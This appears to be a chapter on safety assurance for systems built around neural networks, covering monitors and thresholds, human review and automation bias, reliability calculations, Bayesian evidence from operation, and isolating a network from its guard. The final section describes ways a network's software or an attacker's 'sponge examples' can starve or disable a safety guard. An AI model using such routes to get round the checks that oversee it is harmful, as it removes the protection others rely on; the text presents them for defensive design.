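Automatic methods for choosing a threshold build in a trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) first used the F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are correct. In 116 of 864 trials, this produced a threshold that rejected every input. They then tried the geometric mean of the share of errors caught and the share of correct outputs accepted, which gives both shares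 equal weight however serious a missed error is. Of the lidar monitor's four settings, the 80% setting scores highest on this measure.

Dang and colleagues also tested 24 monitors against nine threats, including blur, new kinds of object and deliberate attacks. The thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the threat that the monitor would later face. Adding a mixture of other threats instead did not work as well, and with the geometric mean it gave worse thresholds than ordinary images alone. A designer who expects fog should therefore tune the monitor with images of fog. The designer should also test it on a threat left out of the tuning, to estimate how many errors it will miss in unexpected conditions.

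## Using a network to advise or share work with a person

Automatic monitors miss errors that nobody designed them to catch, so many designers make a person the guard. The network recommends something, and the person accepts, changes or refuses it. The operators in the hydrogen-refuelling design and many doctors have this role. How well this works depends on how often the person catches the network's errors, which researchers can measure as they would for any other guard.

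### When a person's review is a real check

EASA warns aviation authorities that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It wants the person to have training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its errors, and it asks whether the role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. A reviewer can stop a network's errors only under four conditions:

- The reviewer has information that does not come from the network. Someone who sees only the network's list of detected objects cannot notice that one is missing.
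- There is enough time to judge and act. A worker who has to approve 600 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has 48 seconds for each.
- The reviewer has the skill to recognise a wrong answer.
- The reviewer has the power to refuse, in practice as well as on paper.

Doctors may find it hard to use that power. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) points out that doctors may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation, or for disregarding a correct one.

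Independent information also helps only if the person interprets it correctly. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the 1989 Kegworth air crash, which did not involve AI. A fan blade broke in the left engine of a Boeing 737-400, and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier 737s, in which smoke would have suggested a fault in the right engine, so they shut that one down, although several instruments correctly indicated the left. The left engine then failed, and 47 people died. Bloomfield and Rushby expect similar misunderstandings between people and AI systems, because the two build different models of the same situation. They add that people who supervise automation typically either ignore it or trust it completely.

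### The MASAI breast-screening trial

The best evidence that a person and a network can share safety-related work comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading with AI support.

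In the AI group, a commercial network called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. A radiologist read every examination, and a second radiologist read those with a score of 10. The network also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings.

The most important failures in screening are *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The figures for cancers found and for workload come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarises.

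| | With the network | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

If workload means the number of readings, a 44% reduction implies that only about 12% of the examinations had a second reader.

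### Why non-inferiority is the right test

To claim that a network causes no loss of reliability, engineers have to show that it has not made the system worse by more than a stated amount. An ordinary trial tests for a difference, and a small trial may find none even if the new system is much worse. In a *non-inferiority* trial, engineers instead set a margin in advance and test whether the data rule out a larger loss.

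The MASAI researchers set the margin at 20%. The AI group had 0.88 times as many interval cancers as the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so the trial passed. It did not show that the network reduces interval cancers, and the results are still consistent with an 18% increase, or about one extra interval cancer per 3,200 women. A trial a tenth of the size with the same ratio would have had an interval from about 0.34 to 2.25. Its researchers could have reported "no significant difference" even though using the network might have doubled the number of interval cancers.

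This kind of trial is practical only when failures are fairly common. MASAI's precision came from about 175 interval cancers across the two groups. A system that failed once in a million uses would take about 175 million uses to produce as many failures.

The benefit of finding more cancers is also uncertain. Radiologists with the network found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light during the follow-up period. Some would have appeared later, but others might never have caused harm, in which case treating them did no good. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

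The result also comes from one version of the network. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version that MASAI used with a newer one. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, so under MASAI's rule the other 12.9% would have had only one reader. The newer version gave it to 93.5%, which is an improvement but means that an update can change which women have only one reader.

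### What happens when the advice is wrong

MASAI measured the network's average effect over all examinations. A guard matters most when the network is wrong, and Sánchez describes a few smaller experiments that looked at those cases.

Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

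| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. In one study, even very experienced radiologists failed to give the correct rating in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. By comparison, a safety function at SIL 1, the lowest level, may fail on at most 10% of demands.

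These figures do not apply directly to a clinic. The AI was simulated, no patient depended on the answers, and real products are wrong much less often than 12 times in 40. Fewer errors could make the problem smaller, but each one might be harder to catch because readers would have more reason to trust the product.

A missing warning can also mislead readers. In an eye-tracking study, 10 British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

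This is consistent with MASAI. Suppose a network marks 85 of 100 cancers. Working alone, a reader finds 80% of those 85 and 71% of the other 15, or about 79 in total. With the network, the reader finds 92% of the marked cancers but only 39% of the rest, or about 84 in total. The reader therefore finds more cancers overall with the network, but fewer of the ones it misses. A designer who relies on the reader to catch those misses must use the 39% figure, because the 71% applies only to readers who have not seen the network's output.

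Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy received advice from a language model. One group received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases, and reasoned less accurately than the other doctors. Because all the doctors had taken the course, we can't tell from this trial whether they would have done worse without it. In another experiment, wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy by a similar amount when they believed it came from a human expert as when they believed it came from an AI system.

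Reviewers can also reject good advice. In a trial with 50 doctors and six written cases, those with access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that people gain more from a network when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look again at a marked spot in seconds, but checking a well-written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, though it fits the earlier point that checking is a good safeguard only when it is much easier than finding the answer.

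People who review a program's outputs one at a time can miss some failures, so someone also has to collect the results across cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily judge how the program performed overall.

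### Loss of skill

A person who has to work alone when the network is unavailable is a backup controller. A loss of skill, like a seized valve, can go unnoticed until the backup is needed.

The only direct evidence in Sánchez's review is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Networks that highlight possible growths during the procedure help doctors find more of them. In a randomised trial with 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 54.8% of patients with the network and 40.4% without it. To see how doctors performed without AI after it had been introduced, Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after.

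The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. However, the study was not randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something else at the centres may have changed. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. The study justifies measuring doctors' unassisted performance after introducing a network, but it is weak evidence for how much skill they lose.

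### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. The state's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes some state rules but does not endorse the product. It forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm from the system's outputs.

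Patients upload pictures of their face and answer medical questions. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, the AI treats only mild to moderate acne and can prescribe only treatments that patients put on their skin. Human clinicians handle anything else. Doctors' review loosens in three stages, according to a company post quoted in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

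| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

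The first 100 patients can reveal common mistakes, such as prescribing to people with a different skin condition, but 100 is too few to reveal much about rare harm. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, if none of the 100 has a serious adverse event, the rate is below only about 3% with 95% confidence, and if none of 500 does, it is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients with no serious event. These figures also assume that the company learns of every serious event. The company says it tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, but test cases cannot show what happens to a patient who uses the treatment.

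The agreement target is also weaker than it looks. If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Automation bias may also raise the figure, because the doctors review prescriptions that the AI has already written. In an earlier Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions. According to ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?*, doctors agreed with 91% of its renewal decisions at first and 97% after a second doctor's review, so whether it met a 95% target would depend on which figure was counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the company's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has started an independent review.

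In the third stage, nobody checks most prescriptions individually, so review becomes a way to monitor the whole system. If 1% of prescriptions are wrong and doctors sample 100 in a month, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no wrong ones. The limit on treatments therefore has to provide most of the protection. It works for every patient at every stage without anyone's attention. The same three stages would be much harder to justify for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose.

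### Designs that keep the person's judgement independent

**The person judges first.** If a doctor records a diagnosis before seeing the network's, the network cannot have influenced it. Comparing the two answers can then reveal errors by either side, and the rate of disagreement shows how well the network is performing. The doctor might still abandon a correct answer after seeing a wrong one, so sending disagreements to a third person is safer. This procedure takes longer than approving a recommendation, so in a busy service it may be practical only for a random sample of cases. Using it in Utah's first stage would mean asking the doctors to write their own prescriptions before seeing the AI's.

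**The network only adds scrutiny.** In another breast-screening study, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read each examination without seeing the network's result. If the network's score was high enough, the examination went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this arrangement was superior to conventional reading. When the network misses a cancer, two radiologists have still read the examination without its influence. MASAI's design saves far more work, but a low score removes a reader. A hospital with enough radiologists could reasonably choose ScreenTrustCAD's design, while one that cannot staff double reading has more to gain from MASAI's.

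**The system tests the person.** Airport security software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage to check whether staff notice them. A designer can likewise insert known errors into a network's recommendations, as long as the software withdraws each one before anyone acts on it. One inserted error every two working days gives about 120 tests a year. A reviewer who misses 30 of them has a measured failure rate of 25% for errors of that kind. Engineers can use that rate in a reliability calculation instead of assuming that a person will notice. Regular sessions without the network would test whether the person has lost skill and give them practice.

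## Calculating the reliability of the whole system

A designer can combine the failure probabilities of a network, a monitor and a backup controller into one figure for the whole system. The arithmetic is short, but the probabilities are hard to justify, and the assumption that the parts fail independently is even harder to justify.

### From component failures to a hazard rate

Suppose a network controls a machine continuously and makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours on average. The monitor misses 1 error in 10,000, and the backup fails in 1 of every 100,000 handovers. An error can then lead to a hazard in two ways:

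1. The monitor misses the error. This happens 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ times per hour.
2. The monitor detects the error, but the backup fails. This happens about 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

The total is 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, or one in about 9 million hours, which is within SIL 2. Improving the monitor would help more than improving the backup. Even a perfect backup would lower the total only to 10⁻⁷, while a monitor that missed half as many errors would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is within SIL 3.

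The backup's figure has to include hidden faults. With one hidden fault per 100,000 hours and weekly tests, as in the earlier example, the backup is broken 0.08% of the time. The hazard rate would then be about 9.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, barely within SIL 2.

The network's figure needs careful conversion too, because developers usually measure errors per image, not per hour. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes this kind of conversion for an emergency braking system that requires detections in a minimum number of images. For example, if the network misses a pedestrian in 10% of images, the system brakes after three detections in five images, and the misses are independent, the system fails to brake for 0.9% of pedestrians. But a network that misses someone in a dark coat will probably miss the same person in all five images, so the system could fail to brake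 for close to 10% of pedestrians.

### Errors that also blind the monitor

Suppose that 1% of the network's errors have a cause that also makes the monitor fail, such as low sun shining into a camera that both use. These errors alone produce 10⁻³ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ hazards per hour. The other 99% add about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, so the total is 1.01 × 10⁻⁵, which is about 90 times as high as before and just above the limit for SIL 1.

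The table shows what different improvements would achieve from this point.

| Improvement | Hazards per hour | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| The monitor misses a tenth as many of the other errors | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| The network makes a tenth as many of the other errors | 1.00 × 10⁻⁵ | None |
| A tenth as many errors have a shared cause | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| A hundredth as many errors have a shared cause | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | SIL 2 |

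Improving the network or the monitor makes almost no difference unless it also reduces the errors with a shared cause. The designer should therefore pay for a separate sensor before more training. One per cent is optimistic if the monitor is itself a network, because pairs of networks shared more than 60% of their errors in the classification experiments described earlier.

Testing cannot easily show that shared causes are rare enough. The system returns to SIL 2 only if fewer than about 1 error in 1,100 has a shared cause. To show this with 95% confidence, engineers would need to observe about 3,400 network errors, and the monitor would have to detect every one. At one error per 1,000 hours, this would take 3.4 million hours, slightly longer than testing the whole system directly. A simulation can produce errors faster, but it contains only the shared causes that somebody thought to include.

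### False alarms and availability

A monitor that checks the system ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. With one false alarm per million checks, it intervenes unnecessarily about every 28 hours. Since the network makes a dangerous error only once in 1,000 hours, about 36 of every 37 interventions are unnecessary.

The working time lost depends on how long a restart takes. A warehouse robot that needs 10 minutes loses 0.6% of its working time, while a chemical plant that needs a day would lose almost half.

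False alarms also make the backup take over more often, about 37 times in 1,000 hours instead of once. If every failed handover is dangerous, the backup causes 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour instead of 10⁻⁸. This raises the total for the original system, without shared causes, from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷.

The table shows the effect of raising an imaginary monitor's threshold. The monitor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for safe behaviour and one for dangerous errors. The second row shows the monitor in the example.

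| False alarms per check | Time between false alarms | Errors missed | Hazards per hour if false alarms are harmless | Hazards per hour if every failed handover is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 1 in 77,000 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1 million | 28 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 in 10 million | 12 days | 1 in 1,900 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
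| 1 in 100 million | 116 days | 1 in 470 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

A more sensitive monitor is always safer if false alarms are harmless, so the designer can increase the sensitivity until the interruptions become too disruptive. But if every failed handover is dangerous, the most sensitive of the four settings is the least safe. The third setting then looks like the best compromise, because it is nearly as safe as the second and interrupts the work a tenth as often.

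*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a 1997 American Airlines flight in which an Airbus A300 stalled several times. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, so the monitor mistakenly triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' instrument displays while they were trying to recover.

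In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the computer that controlled fuel transfers kept its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device was measuring the fuel level, but the warning system blocked its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. They suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier and seems unlikely to cause false alarms.

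### What testing can support

By the 3/p rule, 3,000 failure-free hours support the claim that the network makes no more than one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. Ten copies running at the same time could complete this test in under two weeks. However, developers need a network considerably better than the figure they hope to claim, because even one that makes only one dangerous error in 10,000 hours has a 74% chance of passing.

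The guard's figures are much harder to test. To claim that the monitor misses at most 1 error in 10,000, engineers need to test it on about 30,000 errors and have it detect them all. The driving monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* caught 29 of 31 failures. Even if it had caught all 31, engineers could only have claimed that it misses at most about 9% of failures. To support the backup's figure, they would need 300,000 successful handovers.

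Engineers therefore have to assure the guard mainly by analysis, for example by proving that its program meets a formal specification. A proof gives them confidence that the guard has no faults but doesn't produce a failure rate, so they need a way to use that confidence in the calculation.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby's work on this problem began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The target for it was at most 1 failure per 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults. Littlewood and Rushby call such a component "possibly perfect".

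The same reasoning applies to a network with a simple guard. Let p_A be the probability that the network fails on a random demand, and let p_B be the probability that the guard contains any fault that could ever make it fail. Then

probability that the system fails ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if the network and the guard both fail on the same demand.
2. The guard can fail only if it contains a fault. The probability in step 1 is therefore no higher than the probability that the network fails and the guard contains a fault.
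3. A fault in the guard is either there or not, whatever the demand. Knowing that it is there does not make the network more likely to fail on this particular demand, so the two probabilities can be multiplied.

If the network fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the guard contains a fault, the system's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵.

Multiplying the network's failure rate by the guard's, instead of using p_A × p_B, can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 1% of demands are difficult, and the network and the guard each fail on 10% of the difficult demands and on no others. Each fails on 1 demand in 1,000, so multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million demands. But even if their failures on difficult demands are independent, both fail on 1 demand in 10,000, which is 100 times as often. To correct the calculation, engineers would have to know how many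 of the demands that are difficult for one component are also difficult for the other, and they rarely do. The product p_A × p_B avoids this problem because it is based on the worst case, in which a guard with any fault fails every time the network does.

For a network in continuous control, the corresponding bound on the hazard rate is M + F × p_B. F is the network's rate of dangerous errors, p_B is the probability that the guard is faulty, and M is the rate of hazards from anything the network and the guard share, such as a sensor. If the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty, F × p_B is 10⁻⁶ per hour. If 1% of the errors have a shared cause, M is 10⁻⁵ per hour and again makes up most of the bound.

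The second term is an average of two possibilities. There is a 99.9% chance that the guard is perfect and the term's true value is zero, and a 0.1% chance that the guard is faulty and, in the worst case, stops nothing. If a manufacturer sells 1,000 machines with the same guard, a fault would be in all of them, and together they could produce a hazard every hour.

The bound depends on several assumptions:

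- **The guard is simple enough to be perfect.** A guard that uses a neural network to find pedestrians almost certainly has faults, so p_B is close to 1 and the guard earns no credit in the calculation.
- **The guard checks the right thing.** The monitor on the A300 did exactly what its designers had specified, so p_B would not have covered the problem. Similarly, a lidar guard with a flawless program can miss an obstacle in fog. Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must assess how well the monitored property indicates danger as a matter of reliability, because it varies from one situation to another.
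- **The assessor's doubts about the two components are separate.** If the network fails in testing, an assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, and may then trust the guard less too. As Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, point out, the product deals with dependence between failures but not with dependence between beliefs.

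Littlewood and Rushby handle the last problem by adding a term C for everything that could defeat both components, which gives C + p_A × p_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, the limit that British nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common-cause failure. With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both components to 10⁻⁴ would lower the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay at about 10⁻⁵.

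Another method uses confidence levels instead of C. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸. Littlewood and Rushby summarise this as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". The remaining 15% doubt would be far too much for many safety-critical systems.

The values for p_B are expert judgements. Littlewood and Rushby consider 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ credible for a thoroughly verified component, but acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities.

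### Conservative Bayesian Inference

Engineers can also predict more from a system's operating record if they already have confidence that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if engineers know only that a system has run for n hours without failure, it has only about an even chance of surviving another n. If they were already 95% confident that it had no faults, it is likely to run for another 10n hours without failure.

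This result comes from *Conservative Bayesian Inference*. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability for every possible failure rate before seeing any test results, and updates these probabilities as results arrive. Nobody can justify such detailed initial probabilities. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as "we are 90% confident that there is no dangerous fault", and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

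Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, calculate that with 90% prior confidence, a record without accidents gives about 94% confidence in five times as much future operation. For a record of 1,000 hours, one way to see this is to imagine 100 systems:

1. Ninety have no dangerous fault and ten do. Nobody knows how often the ten fail.
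2. If they failed very often, the first 1,000 hours would probably have revealed it. If they failed very rarely, the next 5,000 hours would probably pass without trouble. The worst case lies between, at about one failure in 2,700 hours.
3. At that rate, about seven of the ten faulty systems survive the first 1,000 hours, and only about one survives all 6,000.
4. So about 97 systems pass the first 1,000 hours, and about 91 of these also pass the next 5,000, which is 94%.

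The table shows how confident an assessor must be beforehand to reach 95% or 99% confidence in future operation.

| Future operation compared with past | Prior confidence needed for 95% | Prior confidence needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| The same amount | 82% | 96% |
| 3 times as much | 90% | 98% |
| 5 times as much | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times as much | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times as much | 95% | 99% |

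For 100 times as much operation, nearly all the confidence has to come from the prior evidence, and the operating record adds very little.

Very strict targets remain hard to meet even with Conservative Bayesian Inference. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than average American drivers, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a fatality. Bishop and colleagues report that the method can reduce this to 69 million miles, but only if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the target.

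Few assessors would claim that a large network has no faults, so *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes that assessors start from a weaker claim, such as a stated confidence that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁴. The evidence for this claim would come from the network's design, training and verification. Supporting the claim with this evidence is the weakest step in applying the method to networks, because a proof of robustness around some test images supports only a narrow claim about those images.

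Researchers are still extending the mathematics. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives worst-case probabilities that a system will operate without failure in future, for a wider range of starting assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) covers incomplete records. If a log contains two failures but does not show which of two kinds they were, the assessor calculates the confidence for all three possible combinations and uses the lowest.

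### Bootstrapping from early operation

*Bootstrapping* means using each period of safe operation to justify a longer or larger one. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a system that needs assurance for a billion hours over its lifetime. In the first year only a few copies are in use, so engineers may need confidence for just 100,000 hours. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of failure-free testing can support that. Ten copies could complete that testing in six weeks. The first year's operation then helps to justify the second, and so on.

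A growing fleet uses up this confidence faster. In an example by Bishop and colleagues, a company runs five vehicles for two years without an accident, a total of 120 vehicle-months. With 92% prior confidence, it can be 95% confident about the next 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to cover these, but if ten more vehicles join every month, the fleet covers them in about 10 months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, its confidence always extends at least 15 months ahead.

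Bishop and colleagues think bootstrapping suits vehicles that do limited tasks in controlled places such as mines. For cars on public roads, they consider it suitable only for the early period. Even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have an accident, and in this calculation a single accident removes all the confidence built up so far.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, rejects bootstrapping from test results. In *SCSC Talk* (2022), he argues that both bootstrapping and arguments from a "probably perfect" system expose other road users to undue risk. The slides, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that such schemes "won't work the way you hope they will". Koopman would instead build up the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

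Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence, as theirs does. They concede that early users face a higher estimated risk than later ones, but consider this ethical because the risk is tolerable from the start and the estimate falls as the system operates safely for longer.

This reply is convincing for a system whose safety depends on a guard that engineers can analyse, but much less so for a car that needs a neural network to perceive its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that anyone understands such networks well enough to justify strong prior confidence. They also discuss the risk to early adopters, whereas Koopman is concerned about everyone on the road, including pedestrians who never agreed to take part.

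### When an update invalidates the evidence

All these calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Retraining the network invalidates the evidence from its 3,000 failure-free hours. It can also invalidate the monitor's figures, even if the monitor has not changed.

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) showed this with a simulated car. They tested five successive versions of a driving network with the same lidar monitor, which applied the brakes when it detected an imminent collision. The table compares the results for the second and fifth versions, averaged over four levels of traffic.

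| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per km, network alone | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Share of those crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 58% |
| Crashes per km, network with monitor | 0.154 | 0.174 |

After the further training, the fifth version of the network had fewer crashes without the monitor, but the car had more crashes with it, because more of the network's crashes were of kinds that the monitor could not prevent. An engineer who assumed that the monitor was as effective as before would have predicted 0.107 crashes per km, 39% below the actual rate.

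The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so the figures do not apply to real vehicles. Terrosi and colleagues conclude only that the effect can happen, and that engineers therefore have to test the network and monitor together whenever the network changes.

Retraining the network affects a possibly perfect guard less. The probability p_B concerns only the guard, and the bound already assumes that a faulty guard stops none of the network's errors. Engineers can therefore keep p_B after retraining, provided their analysis of the guard did not rely on the network's behaviour. They still have to measure the new network's error rate and look for new shared causes. If they find a fault in the guard, they can no longer claim perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the whole component must be replaced.

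A system with a record of steady improvement still needs new evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that some updates can make a system worse even when the overall trend is good, and the public is exposed to the latest version.

Evidence collected before a change keeps some value if developers can show that the change probably did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates how much value it keeps when a self-driving vehicle moves to an easier operating domain, where 9% of scenarios are adverse instead of 14%. In this example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios in the old domain provide as much evidence as about 120 in the new one.

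## Isolating the network, updating it and getting the system approved

The calculations so far assume that the network cannot stop its guard from working. But a network can do so even if all its commands are correct, because the software that runs it needs far more memory, computing time and power than a typical guard, and often takes them from the same equipment.

### How a network can disable its guard

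Suppose a robot's guard has to check for obstacles every 50 milliseconds, and its program runs on the same computer as the network. The network could interfere in several ways:

- **Memory.** A bug in the network's software can overwrite the guard's settings, or take up so much memory that the guard's program crashes.
- **Processor time.** If the network spends 200 milliseconds on one image, the guard may miss four checks.
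- **Access to memory.** Processor cores usually share a connection to memory. A network with 100 million four-byte weights that runs 30 times a second may read 12 gigabytes a second over it. The guard's program then has to wait for its own data, even if it has a core to itself.
- **Power and heat.** A sudden load on the network's accelerator, a chip specialised for this kind of arithmetic, can lower the supply voltage and restart the whole computer. A hot chip also slows down to protect itself, which delays the guard.
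- **Data bus.** Several devices often share one cable, called a bus. If camera images fill it, the guard's brake command has to wait.

An attacker could cause some of these failures on purpose. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA warns of "sponge examples", which are inputs designed to make a network compute for as long as possible.

### Separate computers, hypervisors and time limits

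The strongest way to separate the guard from the network is to run the guard on a second computer, with its own power supply and its own connections to the sensors and brakes. The network's commands pass through this computer, which accepts only short messages in a fixed format. Engineers still have to look for anything the two computers share, such as a fuse or a cooling fan.

A second computer adds cost and weight, so designers often divide one computer with a *hypervisor*, a small program that gives each part its own memory and processor time. Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, in *A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, propose dividing the computer into two parts. The critical part contains the monitor, the backup controller and the switch, and only this part can operate the motors and brakes. The other part runs the network under Linux or a similar operating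 system. It can crash, or an attacker can take it over, without making the system unsafe. The rover described earlier had a similar arrangement.

This design limits the guard's choice of sensors. Advanced cameras usually need complicated driver software that exists only for operating systems like Linux, so Biondi and colleagues connect them only to the part of the system that runs the network. The guard has to use simpler sensors, which may be enough to measure distances but not to find pedestrians.

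Even with a hypervisor, the guard and the network still share a power supply and, on many chips, a connection to memory. Engineers therefore have to measure the guard's longest running time while the network's part of the system runs programs that load the memory as heavily as possible. Measurements taken only while the network behaves normally would be little evidence of how slow the guard can get.

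Time limits protect the system from a slow or stuck network. In each 50-millisecond cycle, the computer could run the guard for the first 10 milliseconds and the network for the remaining 40. If the network has not finished by the end of the cycle, the computer interrupts it and runs the guard on time. A timer called a *watchdog* detects the missing output and triggers a switch to the backup.

Networks that share an accelerator can delay each other, because some accelerators cannot interrupt one calculation to start another. If two networks need 25 milliseconds each and are requested at the same time, the second finishes after 50 and misses its time limit. Biondi and colleagues therefore want scheduling software that lets engineers calculate the longest possible delay and set the watchdog accordingly.

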